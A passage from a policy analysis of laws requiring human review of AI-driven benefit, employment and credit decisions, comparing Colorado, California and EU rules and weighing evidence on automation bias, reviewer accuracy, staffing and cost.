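Review on request has some merit because it concentrates officials' time on people who think the decision is wrong, and these people often bring new evidence. It works best where the people affected are well informed and can wait without hardship, as a company disputing a licence fee usually can. Benefit claimants are often poorly informed and would suffer hardship from a delay.

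Suspending the decision during the review can reduce the harm. Under Colorado's August draft, companies had 45 days to complete a review and had to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026). A claimant whose existing benefit the agency wants to end would then go on being paid. Suspension would not help a new claimant, who has no payments to continue, so for new claims the agency would have to review the refusal before issuing it or make interim payments.

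The agency could also combine the two approaches by sending the claimant a provisional refusal with reasons, giving her two weeks to reply, and then having an official review the claim whether or not she replies. This takes longer, but the official can consider any evidence she sends, and she doesn't have to request the review.

### Exceptions for cost

Colorado's right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that partly define this phrase. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. A company that declines to review a decision must support its refusal with specific evidence.

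The August draft also presumed that review was commercially reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that review was impossible or could not change the outcome.

The rules were not yet final in late November. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the Department had asked for the Attorney General's formal opinion, after which the rules would go to the Secretary of State and become final 20 days after publication. A federal court order also restricts enforcement while a lawsuit against the act continues.

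Businesses had argued that they needed more time. Crenshaw asked for the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules or, failing that, to be phased in, and complained that the Department had published no estimate of compliance costs. That complaint is reasonable, because a legislature can't know how many reviews it is ordering without knowing what a review costs.

An exception for cost can also discourage organisations from training reviewers. If the exception takes into account whether qualified reviewers are available, a company that has trained none could argue that it need not provide reviews. A drafter could prevent this by specifying that a shortage doesn't count if the organisation could have avoided it.

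"Commercially reasonable" is an odd test for a public agency, since it sells nothing. The nearest equivalent would be "so far as resources allow", but a government could then take away the right to review by cutting the agency's budget. A safer rule would have no exception for cost and would limit the number of reviews by covering fewer types of decision.

### The reviewer's powers and knowledge

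Unlike the documents in Green's survey, SB 26-189 defines meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and must not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it, but the company does not have to show her the source code.

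California's employment law requires much less. The employer must "direct a human" to corroborate the decision, but the statute sets no requirements for that person's training, seniority or independence. The employer cannot use an output that the reviewer concludes is misleading, but it could give the job to a junior clerk who reports to the manager who wants to dismiss the worker. California's separate privacy regulations, which Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) summarises, are stricter on this point. Under them, a reviewer counts only if she understands and evaluates the output, considers relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

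Colorado's August draft tried to shield junior reviewers from pressure by their superiors. Whenever feasible, the reviewer would be someone who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer's decision, and the company would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. According to Duane Morris, the reviewer also could not use automated decision-making technology in the review. Without that ban, a company could have a second AI review the first one's decision and a person sign the result.

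The ban on defaulting to the system's output is hard to enforce in a single case, because a reviewer's agreement with the AI looks the same whether she read the file closely or not at all. The difference can be seen in records of many cases. The August draft required companies to record who carried out each review and when, what evidence the reviewer had, what she decided and her written reasons. If the timestamps show that reviewers at the agency confirmed 3,000 refusals in an average of 40 seconds each, that is enough evidence that they were defaulting to the system's output, even if nobody knows what they were thinking.

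Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

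Article 14 does not generally require anyone to review individual decisions before they take effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A benefits agency could therefore buy a system that satisfies Article 14 and still let it refuse claims by itself, unless another rule prevented this.

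Legal 500 reports that, under a 2026 amendment, the duties will apply only from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the act, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Evidence that Green cites from courts and police forces suggests that even a reviewer with all these powers may use them badly. A statute can give the reviewer authority and information, but experiments are needed to find out whether her decisions are any better.

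### The evidence the reviewer must consult

A reviewer who reads only the AI's output can check whether it is plausible but not whether it is true, so the rule has to specify what else she must read.

SB 947 is weak here because it requires the reviewer to corroborate the decision but accepts either the data behind the output "or" other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. Suppose the benefits agency's attendance software recommends dismissing a caseworker for twelve unexplained absences, when she was at work but a faulty door reader failed to record her arrival. The reviewer could check only the door log, find the same twelve absences and confirm the dismissal. The claims the caseworker completed on those days would have shown that she was at work. Replacing "or" with "and" would require the reviewer to look beyond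 the log.

Colorado's wording, "relevant, available primary evidence", is closer to what a benefits agency needs. For a claim, this would mean the payslips, doctor's letter and tenancy agreement rather than the AI's account of them. The wording also covers the common case in which the AI reasons correctly from an incorrect record, such as one that lists the earnings of another person with the same name.

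The word "available" still leaves a gap. If a claimant does not know that the agency thinks she has a second job, she will not send the letter from her former employer showing that she left that job, and the reviewer will find nothing in the file to contradict the AI. The quality of the review therefore depends partly on what the agency tells the claimant beforehand.

### Notice to the person affected

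SB 26-189 requires companies to give two notices. Before using a covered system, a company must tell people that it will use one, which it can do through a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it, explain how to get more details, and state the person's rights to correct her data and ask for a review.

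Allowing thirty days to explain a decision could be too long for a benefit claimant. If she has a month from the decision to appeal, the explanation might arrive on the last day. SB 947 avoids this problem for workers by requiring employers to give notice with the decision. The employer must tell the worker that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, whom to contact, and that it may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

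A rule can require too much notice. If workers receive a notice every time software sets their shifts, they will probably have stopped reading by the time one arrives about their dismissal. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, objecting in part to its "unfocused notification" requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

But SB 947 ties notice to the same trigger as review, so an employer that decides it did not "primarily rely" on the system does not have to send a notice. The worker may then never find out that there was a system, in which case she will not complain and the employer will not have to prove anything. A drafter can avoid this by giving notice a broader trigger than review. The benefits agency could mention the AI in every refusal letter that followed an AI recommendation, which would add one sentence to a letter it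 already sends.

### Enforcement

Neither state gives the person affected a new right to sue when its rules are broken. In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce them. Until 2030, he must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated. For the first financial year, the act gave the Department of Law $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post, which is very little for a law that covers hiring, lending and housing across the state.

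California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. An article on workers' remedies in the National Law Review (2026) argues that this enforcement is too weak. Workers cannot recover lost wages or damages for distress under SB 947, though another statute may let them sue for penalties on the state's behalf. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let workers sue for their actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, and twice that for wilful or repeated violations. According to the article, the bill is unlikely to pass.

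The objection is strong for large employers. A company that dismissed 100 people without the required check would owe $50,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, which may be less than the cost of hiring and training reviewers. Prosecutors can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, but only if they take up the case.

SB 947's supporters can defend its narrow scope on practical and political grounds. The law covers discipline and dismissal, where a worker has most to lose, and leaves out hiring, pay and shifts. An employer can realistically examine each dismissal but would struggle to examine every weekly rota, and a duty that nobody can perform soon becomes a formality. SB 947 also became law, whereas the broader SB 7 passed both houses but did not. Unions and employers can opt out of SB 947 through a collective agreement if the agreement explicitly waives the law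 and protects workers from algorithmic management.

These are good reasons to cover fewer decisions, but they don't justify weak remedies for the decisions that remain. A law could apply only to dismissals and still let a worker recover the wages she lost because nobody checked the door log.

Fines are a poor remedy against a public agency because they mostly move money from one public account to another. A rule would be more effective if it gave an unreviewed refusal no legal effect and let the claimant enforce this before a tribunal. The agency would then have its own reason to carry out the reviews, and the claimant would not have to wait for a prosecutor to act.

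### Two clauses for the benefits agency

A weak clause could follow the pattern of Article 22:

> A claimant has the right not to be refused a benefit by a decision based solely on automated processing. A claimant who receives such a decision may ask for a human to review it.

A strong clause has to settle each of the choices above:

> 1. If software has recommended, scored or summarised a claim, the agency may not refuse, reduce or end the benefit until an official has reviewed the claim under this section.
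> 2. The official must have the power to grant the claim, the training to decide it without the software, and access to the main reasons for the software's output.
> 3. The official must read the claimant's own evidence, check any disputed fact against a source the software did not use, if one exists, and record reasons specific to the claim.
> 4. The decision letter must state what the software recommended, who reviewed the claim and how to appeal.
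> 5. A decision made without this review has no effect, and the agency must pay the benefit until it makes a valid one. On appeal, the agency must prove that the review took place.

The fifth part will sometimes mean paying people who do not qualify. The agency can avoid that cost by doing the reviews.

| Case | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| The AI refuses a claim and nobody looks | Covered | Covered |
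| An official signs a refusal without opening the file | Missed | Covered |
| The AI's summary leaves out a vital letter | Missed | Covered |
| The AI keeps asking for documents and never decides | Missed | Missed |
| A chatbot wrongly tells someone not to apply | Missed | Missed |
| The AI picks a claimant for investigation | Missed | Missed |
| The AI recommends a payment that is not due | Missed | Missed |
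| A reviewer does everything required and still confirms a wrong refusal | Missed | Missed |

The drafter can repair some of the strong clause's gaps. The law could treat a claim that is still undecided after 60 days as a refusal, so the rule would also cover claims stalled by endless requests for documents. It could also extend the first part of the clause to investigations. For wrong payments, the agency would still have to check a sample, because reviewing all 70,000 proposed grants would more than triple the work.

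The wording of the rule cannot fix the last row of the table. If the agency adopts the weak clause and has officials sign everything the AI proposes, all 1,500 wrong refusals fall outside the clause, and the claimants have no right to ask for a review. Under the strong clause, a trained official reviews each of the 1,500 with the evidence in front of her. If officials correct half of them, 750 people still go without money they were owed.

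## Whether human reviewers correct AI errors

The number of the agency's 1,500 wrong refusals that a trained official would correct depends on how well people judge a machine's output. Researchers have tested how well caseworkers, law students, social workers, doctors and recruiters do this.

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong AI output or by changing a correct one. Her catch rate is the share of wrong outputs she corrects, and her false override rate is the share of correct outputs she changes. Legislators require review because they want a high catch rate, but false overrides can cancel out the benefit of the errors she catches.

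### Automation bias and its opposite

Green explains that automation bias can cause errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as if an official at the agency signed a refusal although a payslip in the file showed that the claimant qualified. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as if the official overlooked a forged tenancy agreement that the AI had not flagged.

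Agreeing with a wrong output does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure, which counts only cases where someone abandoned an initially correct answer for the system's wrong one. A trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), also used a strict definition. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologists did harm by adopting its error. They may have made mistakes of their own in the other 108.

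The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, or rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Both faults can appear in the same group of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the work of a benefits agency. In mid-2025 the researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the eligibility rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance so they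 could control how many were wrong.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped the caseworkers on average. But on easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds compared with the control group, so many who would have known the answer must have followed the chatbot.

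The caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got 35% of the hard questions wrong. Once the chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%, they would have scored higher by copying its answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and suggest that the caseworkers did not fully trust the chatbot and could not tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

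An official deciding real claims would probably do better, because the researchers chose difficult questions and asked participants not to look anything up. The caseworkers also advise applicants on many programmes, whereas an agency official specialises in a few. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that review will improve a good system. The caseworkers with the best chatbots saw suggestions that were at least 96% correct, but their own answers were 76% correct.

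### Reviewers who could check the evidence

Reviewers did better in an experiment on default judgments, which courts issue when the person being sued does not respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and its staff spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector. In 4% of them, defects should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the court should have reduced the amount. The court had also granted all 92 requests in a random sample, including six that it should have rejected. These reviews did not involve AI, so officials can rubber-stamp a creditor's paperwork as well as a machine's recommendation.

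The researchers then trained 66 law students to review these cases and randomly gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. The assistant advised on whether a case met each of seven legal requirements and quoted supporting passages from the file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it, and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some on questions that unaided students got right.

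It is less certain that the students improved on the assistant. Students using it did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that this advantage was statistically significant. The students were 92% accurate in judging whether the creditor had proved the debtor's address, compared with 89% for the assistant alone. They were less accurate than the assistant in judging whether the request matched the original complaint, at 91% compared with 93%.

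The students probably succeeded partly because they could check a quotation against the file much faster than they could search 55 pages for the answer. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations make people rely more on wrong advice if they only describe the AI's reasoning, but can reduce this reliance if they let people verify the answer. Similarly, *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. This suggests that a benefits agency's AI should show the official the payslip it relied on, not just explain why it recommended refusal.

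### Reviewers who know something the AI does not

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. In a sample of 4,681, children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

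The social workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores, and Grimon and Mills estimate that teams using the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They had to estimate this because letting the algorithm decide by itself was neither lawful nor practical. A plausible explanation is that the algorithm used past child welfare records, whereas the workers also knew what the caller had just reported and could judge whether the family's situation had changed. An earlier study of a similar tool in Allegheny County, which Green cites, also found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

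Medical trials provide less evidence that a human improves on the AI's work. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors using AI did better than AI alone. In an earlier trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. Trials like these often give the doctor and the AI the same written case, so the doctor has little extra information to contribute.

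A benefits official who reads only the file the AI read is in a similar position. If she phones the claimant, she may learn that the second job listed in the file ended in March. Better models will not remove the official's advantage unless they can also get the missing information.

### Discriminatory advice

Legislators also expect reviewers to stop AI from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that favoured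 men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. They had tended to favour women when working without AI, but discriminated against women and against Italians when using the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

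Yet even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more from the experiment by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

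People may follow biased advice more closely when they have little other basis for a decision. In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose whom to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices tended to reproduce the bias in the AI's suggestions. Reviewing one case at a time also makes discrimination hard to see, because each refusal can look reasonable even if most of the people refused share one nationality.

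### Police officers and judges

Older evidence from criminal justice shows human reviewers trusting AI too much in some cases and overriding it badly in others. When London police tried out live facial recognition, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, according to research that Green cites. American judges have often overridden algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

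Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier practice, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A trial in the first few months of a new system could therefore be misleading about how officials will use it later.

Fear of blame may partly explain why the judges overrode in one direction. A judge may face public anger if she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but hardly anyone will notice if she jails someone who would have caused no trouble. Benefits officials can face similar pressure. If managers criticise them for paying people who don't qualify but never for refusing people who do, they have a reason to question the AI's approvals but not its refusals.

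### When review reduces errors

Whether review reduces errors depends on the AI's error rate (e), the reviewer's catch rate (c) and her false override rate (f). In a yes-or-no decision, changing a wrong output always makes it right, and changing a correct output always makes it wrong. Out of N decisions, the number of errors is:

- without review: N × e
- with review: N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f]

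The first term in the square brackets covers AI errors that the reviewer misses, and the second covers errors that she introduces. Review reduces the total only if she corrects more errors than she introduces:

**e × c > (1 − e) × f**

At the illustrative agency, the AI gets 5,000 claims wrong and 95,000 right. Suppose officials review them all, with a catch rate of 30% and a false override rate of 2%. They correct 1,500 errors but introduce 1,900 new ones, so total errors rise to 5,400. If their false override rate is 1%, they introduce only 950, and total errors fall to 4,450. Whether review helps or harms therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point, which nobody would notice by watching officials at work.

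This condition means that more than half of the reviewer's changes must be right. With a 2% false override rate, officials make 3,400 changes, and 44% of them are right. With a 1% rate, they make 2,450 changes, and 61% are right.

The next table shows how high the false override rate can go before review stops reducing errors.

| AI error rate | Limit if reviewers catch 30% of errors | Limit if reviewers catch 60% of errors |
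|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Agencies often know how many AI outputs their officials change, because the software records each change, but they are less likely to know how many of those changes were right.

Suppose officials at the agency change 2,450 outputs, or 2.45% of the total. The same override rate would leave 2,550 errors if every change corrects an error, or 7,450 if every change makes a correct output wrong.

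A low override rate may mean only that the AI is usually right, and a high one isn't evidence of good review, as the American judges showed. To learn anything from the rate, the agency has to find out the correct answer in a sample of cases, including some in which officials did not override the AI.

### Review of better AI systems

As AI improves, it becomes harder for human review to reduce errors. If the agency replaces its system with one that is wrong in only 1% of claims, officials who catch 30% of its errors must wrongly change fewer than about three in every thousand correct outputs for review to reduce errors overall. People may not be consistent enough to do this. In the study of default judgments, trained research assistants applied the same written guidelines to the same cases, yet pairs of them disagreed on 3 to 12% of cases for five of the seven requirements.

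Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems improve, because the remaining errors are likely to be subtler and reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on AI that gave them direct answers. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to spot even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

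Review can still reduce errors if the agency concentrates it on claims where the AI is more likely to be wrong. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 claims involve irregular earnings, and that the original system gets 20% of these wrong. If officials review only these claims, catching 30% of the errors and wrongly overriding 2% of the correct decisions, they correct 600 errors and introduce 160. The agency's total falls from 5,000 to 4,560. If they reviewed every claim with the same rates, the total would rise to 5,400. This approach depends on knowing where errors are concentrated, and it leaves errors in apparently simple claims uncorrected.

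### Limits of the calculation

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly refusing someone the money for her rent is usually worse than paying someone who does not qualify. Suppose officials review only the 30,000 proposed refusals, 1,500 of which are wrong. If they catch 30% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly override 2% of the correct ones, they correct 450 errors but introduce 570 wrong grants, so total errors rise by 120. The review still reduces total harm if a wrong refusal does at least 27% more harm than a wrong grant.

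It also counts each correction once. An official who notices that the AI has misread a new type of payslip may help only one claimant by overriding it, but she could prevent hundreds of further errors if she reports the fault and the agency fixes it.

The formula applies only when there are two possible answers and one of them is right. If the AI miscalculates a payment, the official may replace the amount with another wrong one. The formula also does not work for hardship exemptions, which may have no agreed answer, and it leaves out the value of having someone answerable for the decision.

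### What the human is for

Green concluded in 2022 that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that laws expect of them. He argues that human oversight policies therefore create a false sense of security, make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and let agencies and software suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff. He would rely mainly on oversight by institutions rather than by individual reviewers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that putting a human in the loop leads to more use of AI but may reduce accuracy.

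The newer evidence weakens the first part of Green's argument. The child protection trial and the default judgment experiment suggest that people can work well with an algorithm if they have information it lacks or a quick way to check its answers. But most review laws guarantee neither condition. An agency that has not tested its own reviewers has no basis to assume they will perform like the social workers in the trial, so Green's warning about false security still applies.

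Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers often add humans carelessly. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness, expecting to get the strengths of both. The combination has problems of its own, such as automation bias, so Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the whole system, including the software, people and surrounding organisation. They draw on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

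Unlike Green, they emphasise that humans serve purposes besides correcting errors. They identify nine roles and argue that lawmakers should decide which ones they want before writing the rule. The last column of the table applies these roles to the benefits agency.

| Role | Purpose | What the official would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and poor treatment of unusual cases | Time, evidence and power to change the result |
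| Resilience | Stop the system or take over in an emergency | A way to switch it off and the skill to decide claims unaided |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | The file and the main reasons for the AI's output |
| Dignitary | Respect the dignity of the person affected | A conversation with the claimant |
| Accountability | Give people someone to hold responsible | Real control over the result |
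| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that the agency has done something | Little more than her presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A limit on how many claims she decides a day |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A post |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Knowledge of the system and contact with claimants |

This approach explains why an agency might keep a reviewer who fails the error test. An official who meets refused claimants, explains the decisions and listens to their objections may be worth employing even if she seldom changes the result. But an agency whose reviewers miss most errors can also use the list as an excuse, saying that their real purpose was to protect claimants' dignity even if they have never spoken to a claimant. A law can prevent this by stating each reviewer's role in advance and giving her what the role requires.

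The strong clause gives the official corrective, justificatory and accountability roles. Holding her accountable is unfair if she has no real control over the result. Chiodo and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails. An official who has to sign 400 refusals a day is in that position, because she can lose her job over a mistake she had no time to find.

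## Staffing and testing human review

An official who signs 400 refusals in a seven-hour day has about a minute for each. Whether she can review them more carefully depends mostly on her managers, who decide what appears on her screen, how many claims she gets and what happens when she disagrees with the AI. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a brief on public benefits from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, advises agencies to count the cost of oversight before adopting an AI system, because that cost will probably offset the savings they hope for. The brief concedes that research has not yet shown which kind of review works best for benefits, so an agency has to test its own procedure.

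### Who reviews, and what she sees first

The right reviewer depends on the purpose of the review. Dinstein and Kim, executives at the professional services firm Marsh McLennan, argue in an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP that a reviewer needs to know the subject if the aim is accuracy, and the law if the aim is legal compliance. If the aim is fairness, the organisation must first define how to measure it. For refusals at the illustrative benefits agency, this suggests using an experienced caseworker who could decide the claim without AI.

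She could work through each claim in this order:

1. She reads the claimant's own documents while the software hides the AI's output.
2. She records a provisional decision and the main fact behind it.
3. The software shows the AI's recommendation and the documents it relied on.
4. She makes the final decision and writes her reasons.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues as evidence that wrong AI output sways people less if they have already made their own judgment. Having officials decide before they see the AI's output also creates a record of automation bias, because the agency can see when an official abandoned a correct decision to match the AI's wrong one.

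The drawback is that the official spends as long on the claim as she would without AI. The law students in the default judgment experiment saved time by seeing the assistant's advice as they worked, but they were mostly checking whether a file met set requirements. The agency could show the AI's output first for checks like this, such as whether a payslip matches the declared earnings, and hide it when the official has to weigh conflicting evidence.

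An experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants is further evidence that she needs the documents at the third step, not just an explanation from the AI. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor.

### Recording reasons and protecting disagreement

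In many systems, an official must give reasons only when she overrides the AI. Agreeing is therefore quicker, which gives an official with a long queue an incentive to agree. The agency should require the same record whether she agrees or overrides: her provisional decision, the documents she opened, the fact that settled the claim and her final decision.

A human reviewer's job description should state that she may override the AI and to what extent. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of staff who set a person's level of care. An official who can replace the AI's figure has much more authority than one who can adjust it only by a fixed margin.

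The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a formal process for settling disagreements between an official and a system that reports high confidence, and a power for officials to halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. The agency could require a manager who wants to reverse an official's override to read the file and sign her own written reasons. It should also exclude the number of claims closed from officials' performance reviews, since a speed target penalises them for reading files properly.

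### Minutes, posts and money

The number of reviewers the agency needs is:

**reviewers = claims × minutes per claim ÷ 60 ÷ working hours per reviewer**

The table assumes that each reviewer works 1,500 hours and costs $60,000 a year. Both figures are illustrative, and the numbers of reviewers are rounded.

| What officials review | Minutes per claim | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers | Cost a year | AI errors among these claims |
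|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 claims | 15 | 25,000 | 17 | $1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| All 100,000 claims | 2 | 3,333 | 2 | $133,000 | 5,000 |
| The 30,000 proposed refusals | 15 | 7,500 | 5 | $300,000 | 1,500 |
| A flagged 20,000 claims | 15 | 5,000 | 3 | $200,000 | 3,000 |

In both of the first two rows, a human reviews every claim, but the second row gives less protection because in two minutes an official can read only the AI's summary and perhaps one document. An agency that lets its budget determine the review time will tend to end up with the second row. It should instead time careful officials on a sample of claims and use the result to set both its staffing and the maximum number of claims per shift. At 15 minutes per claim, an official can review at most 28 claims in seven hours.

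The EDPS checklist suggests that at least two people independently check each decision with legal effects. For refusals, this would take 10 reviewers instead of 5. If each reviewer notices 30% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together would notice 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). The real gain would be smaller, since a misleading file is likely to mislead them both. Two reviewers would also raise more false alarms, so someone would have to settle their disagreements.

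Staffing also has to grow with the caseload, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out. If a recession raises claims to 120,000 a year, full review at 15 minutes each takes 20 people. If the agency keeps its 17 reviewers, it must cut each review to less than 13 minutes or let a backlog build up.

### Reviewing only some claims

The last row of the table assumes the agency can flag the fifth of claims that contain 60% of the errors. It might flag claims where records conflict or the AI reports low confidence. The error rate would be 15% among the flagged claims and 2.5% among the rest.

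Selective review, as with the claims involving irregular earnings, can leave fewer errors than full review. With a 30% catch rate and a 1% false override rate, selective review leaves 4,270 errors here, compared with 4,450 for full review, at a fifth of the cost. If the false override rate stays at 1%, full review leaves fewer errors once the catch rate passes 39%.

Under selective review, even good reviewers can't catch 2,000 errors, because the claims containing them are never flagged. The people affected may have something in common, such as a type of job that the flagging rule handles badly. The agency therefore needs to check a random sample of unflagged claims too, and compare error rates between groups of claimants.

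Selective review may also fail to meet a legal duty. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* says that, under draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), human involvement counts only if it happens for every decision, not in occasional spot checks. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on recruitment, gives the example of a manager who reads the applications that software has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although the manager made every decision. By this reasoning, the decisions on the benefits agency's 80,000 unflagged claims would be solely automated, and the agency would need the legal safeguards that apply to such decisions.

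### The cost of delay

Review also makes claimants wait. In the recession example, 17 officials can review 102,000 claims a year, which leaves 18,000 waiting at the end of the first year. Someone who joined the queue then would wait about nine weeks.

If officials review every claim before payment and review takes a week, the 66,500 people whose claims the AI correctly proposes to grant will wait an extra week for money they are owed. Some will borrow or miss rent. If officials review only the refusals, the agency can pay the grants at once, and the only people owed money who have to wait are the 1,500 whom the AI would have wrongly refused. The agency can check a sample of grants after payment, though it may have to recover some money.

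Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming claims approved when they cannot provide timely oversight. If 1,000 proposed refusals pass the deadline, 950 of them correct, and the benefit is $200 a week, the agency pays ineligible claimants $190,000 for each week of delay. Reviewing all 1,000 claims would have taken 250 hours, or about $10,000 of staff time, so the presumption gives the agency a strong financial reason to employ enough reviewers. However, claimants who do not qualify may spend the money and later face a demand for repayment, so the rule should bar the agency from reclaiming what it paid because of its own delay.

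### Testing with known answers

The agency can measure its officials' catch rate by placing claims with known answers among the real ones. The EDPS briefing describes a similar system used in airports, Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans of bags at unpredictable times and then tells the screener whether she spotted them. This measures screeners' performance and helps keep them alert.

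The number of known errors the agency needs is:

**n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²**

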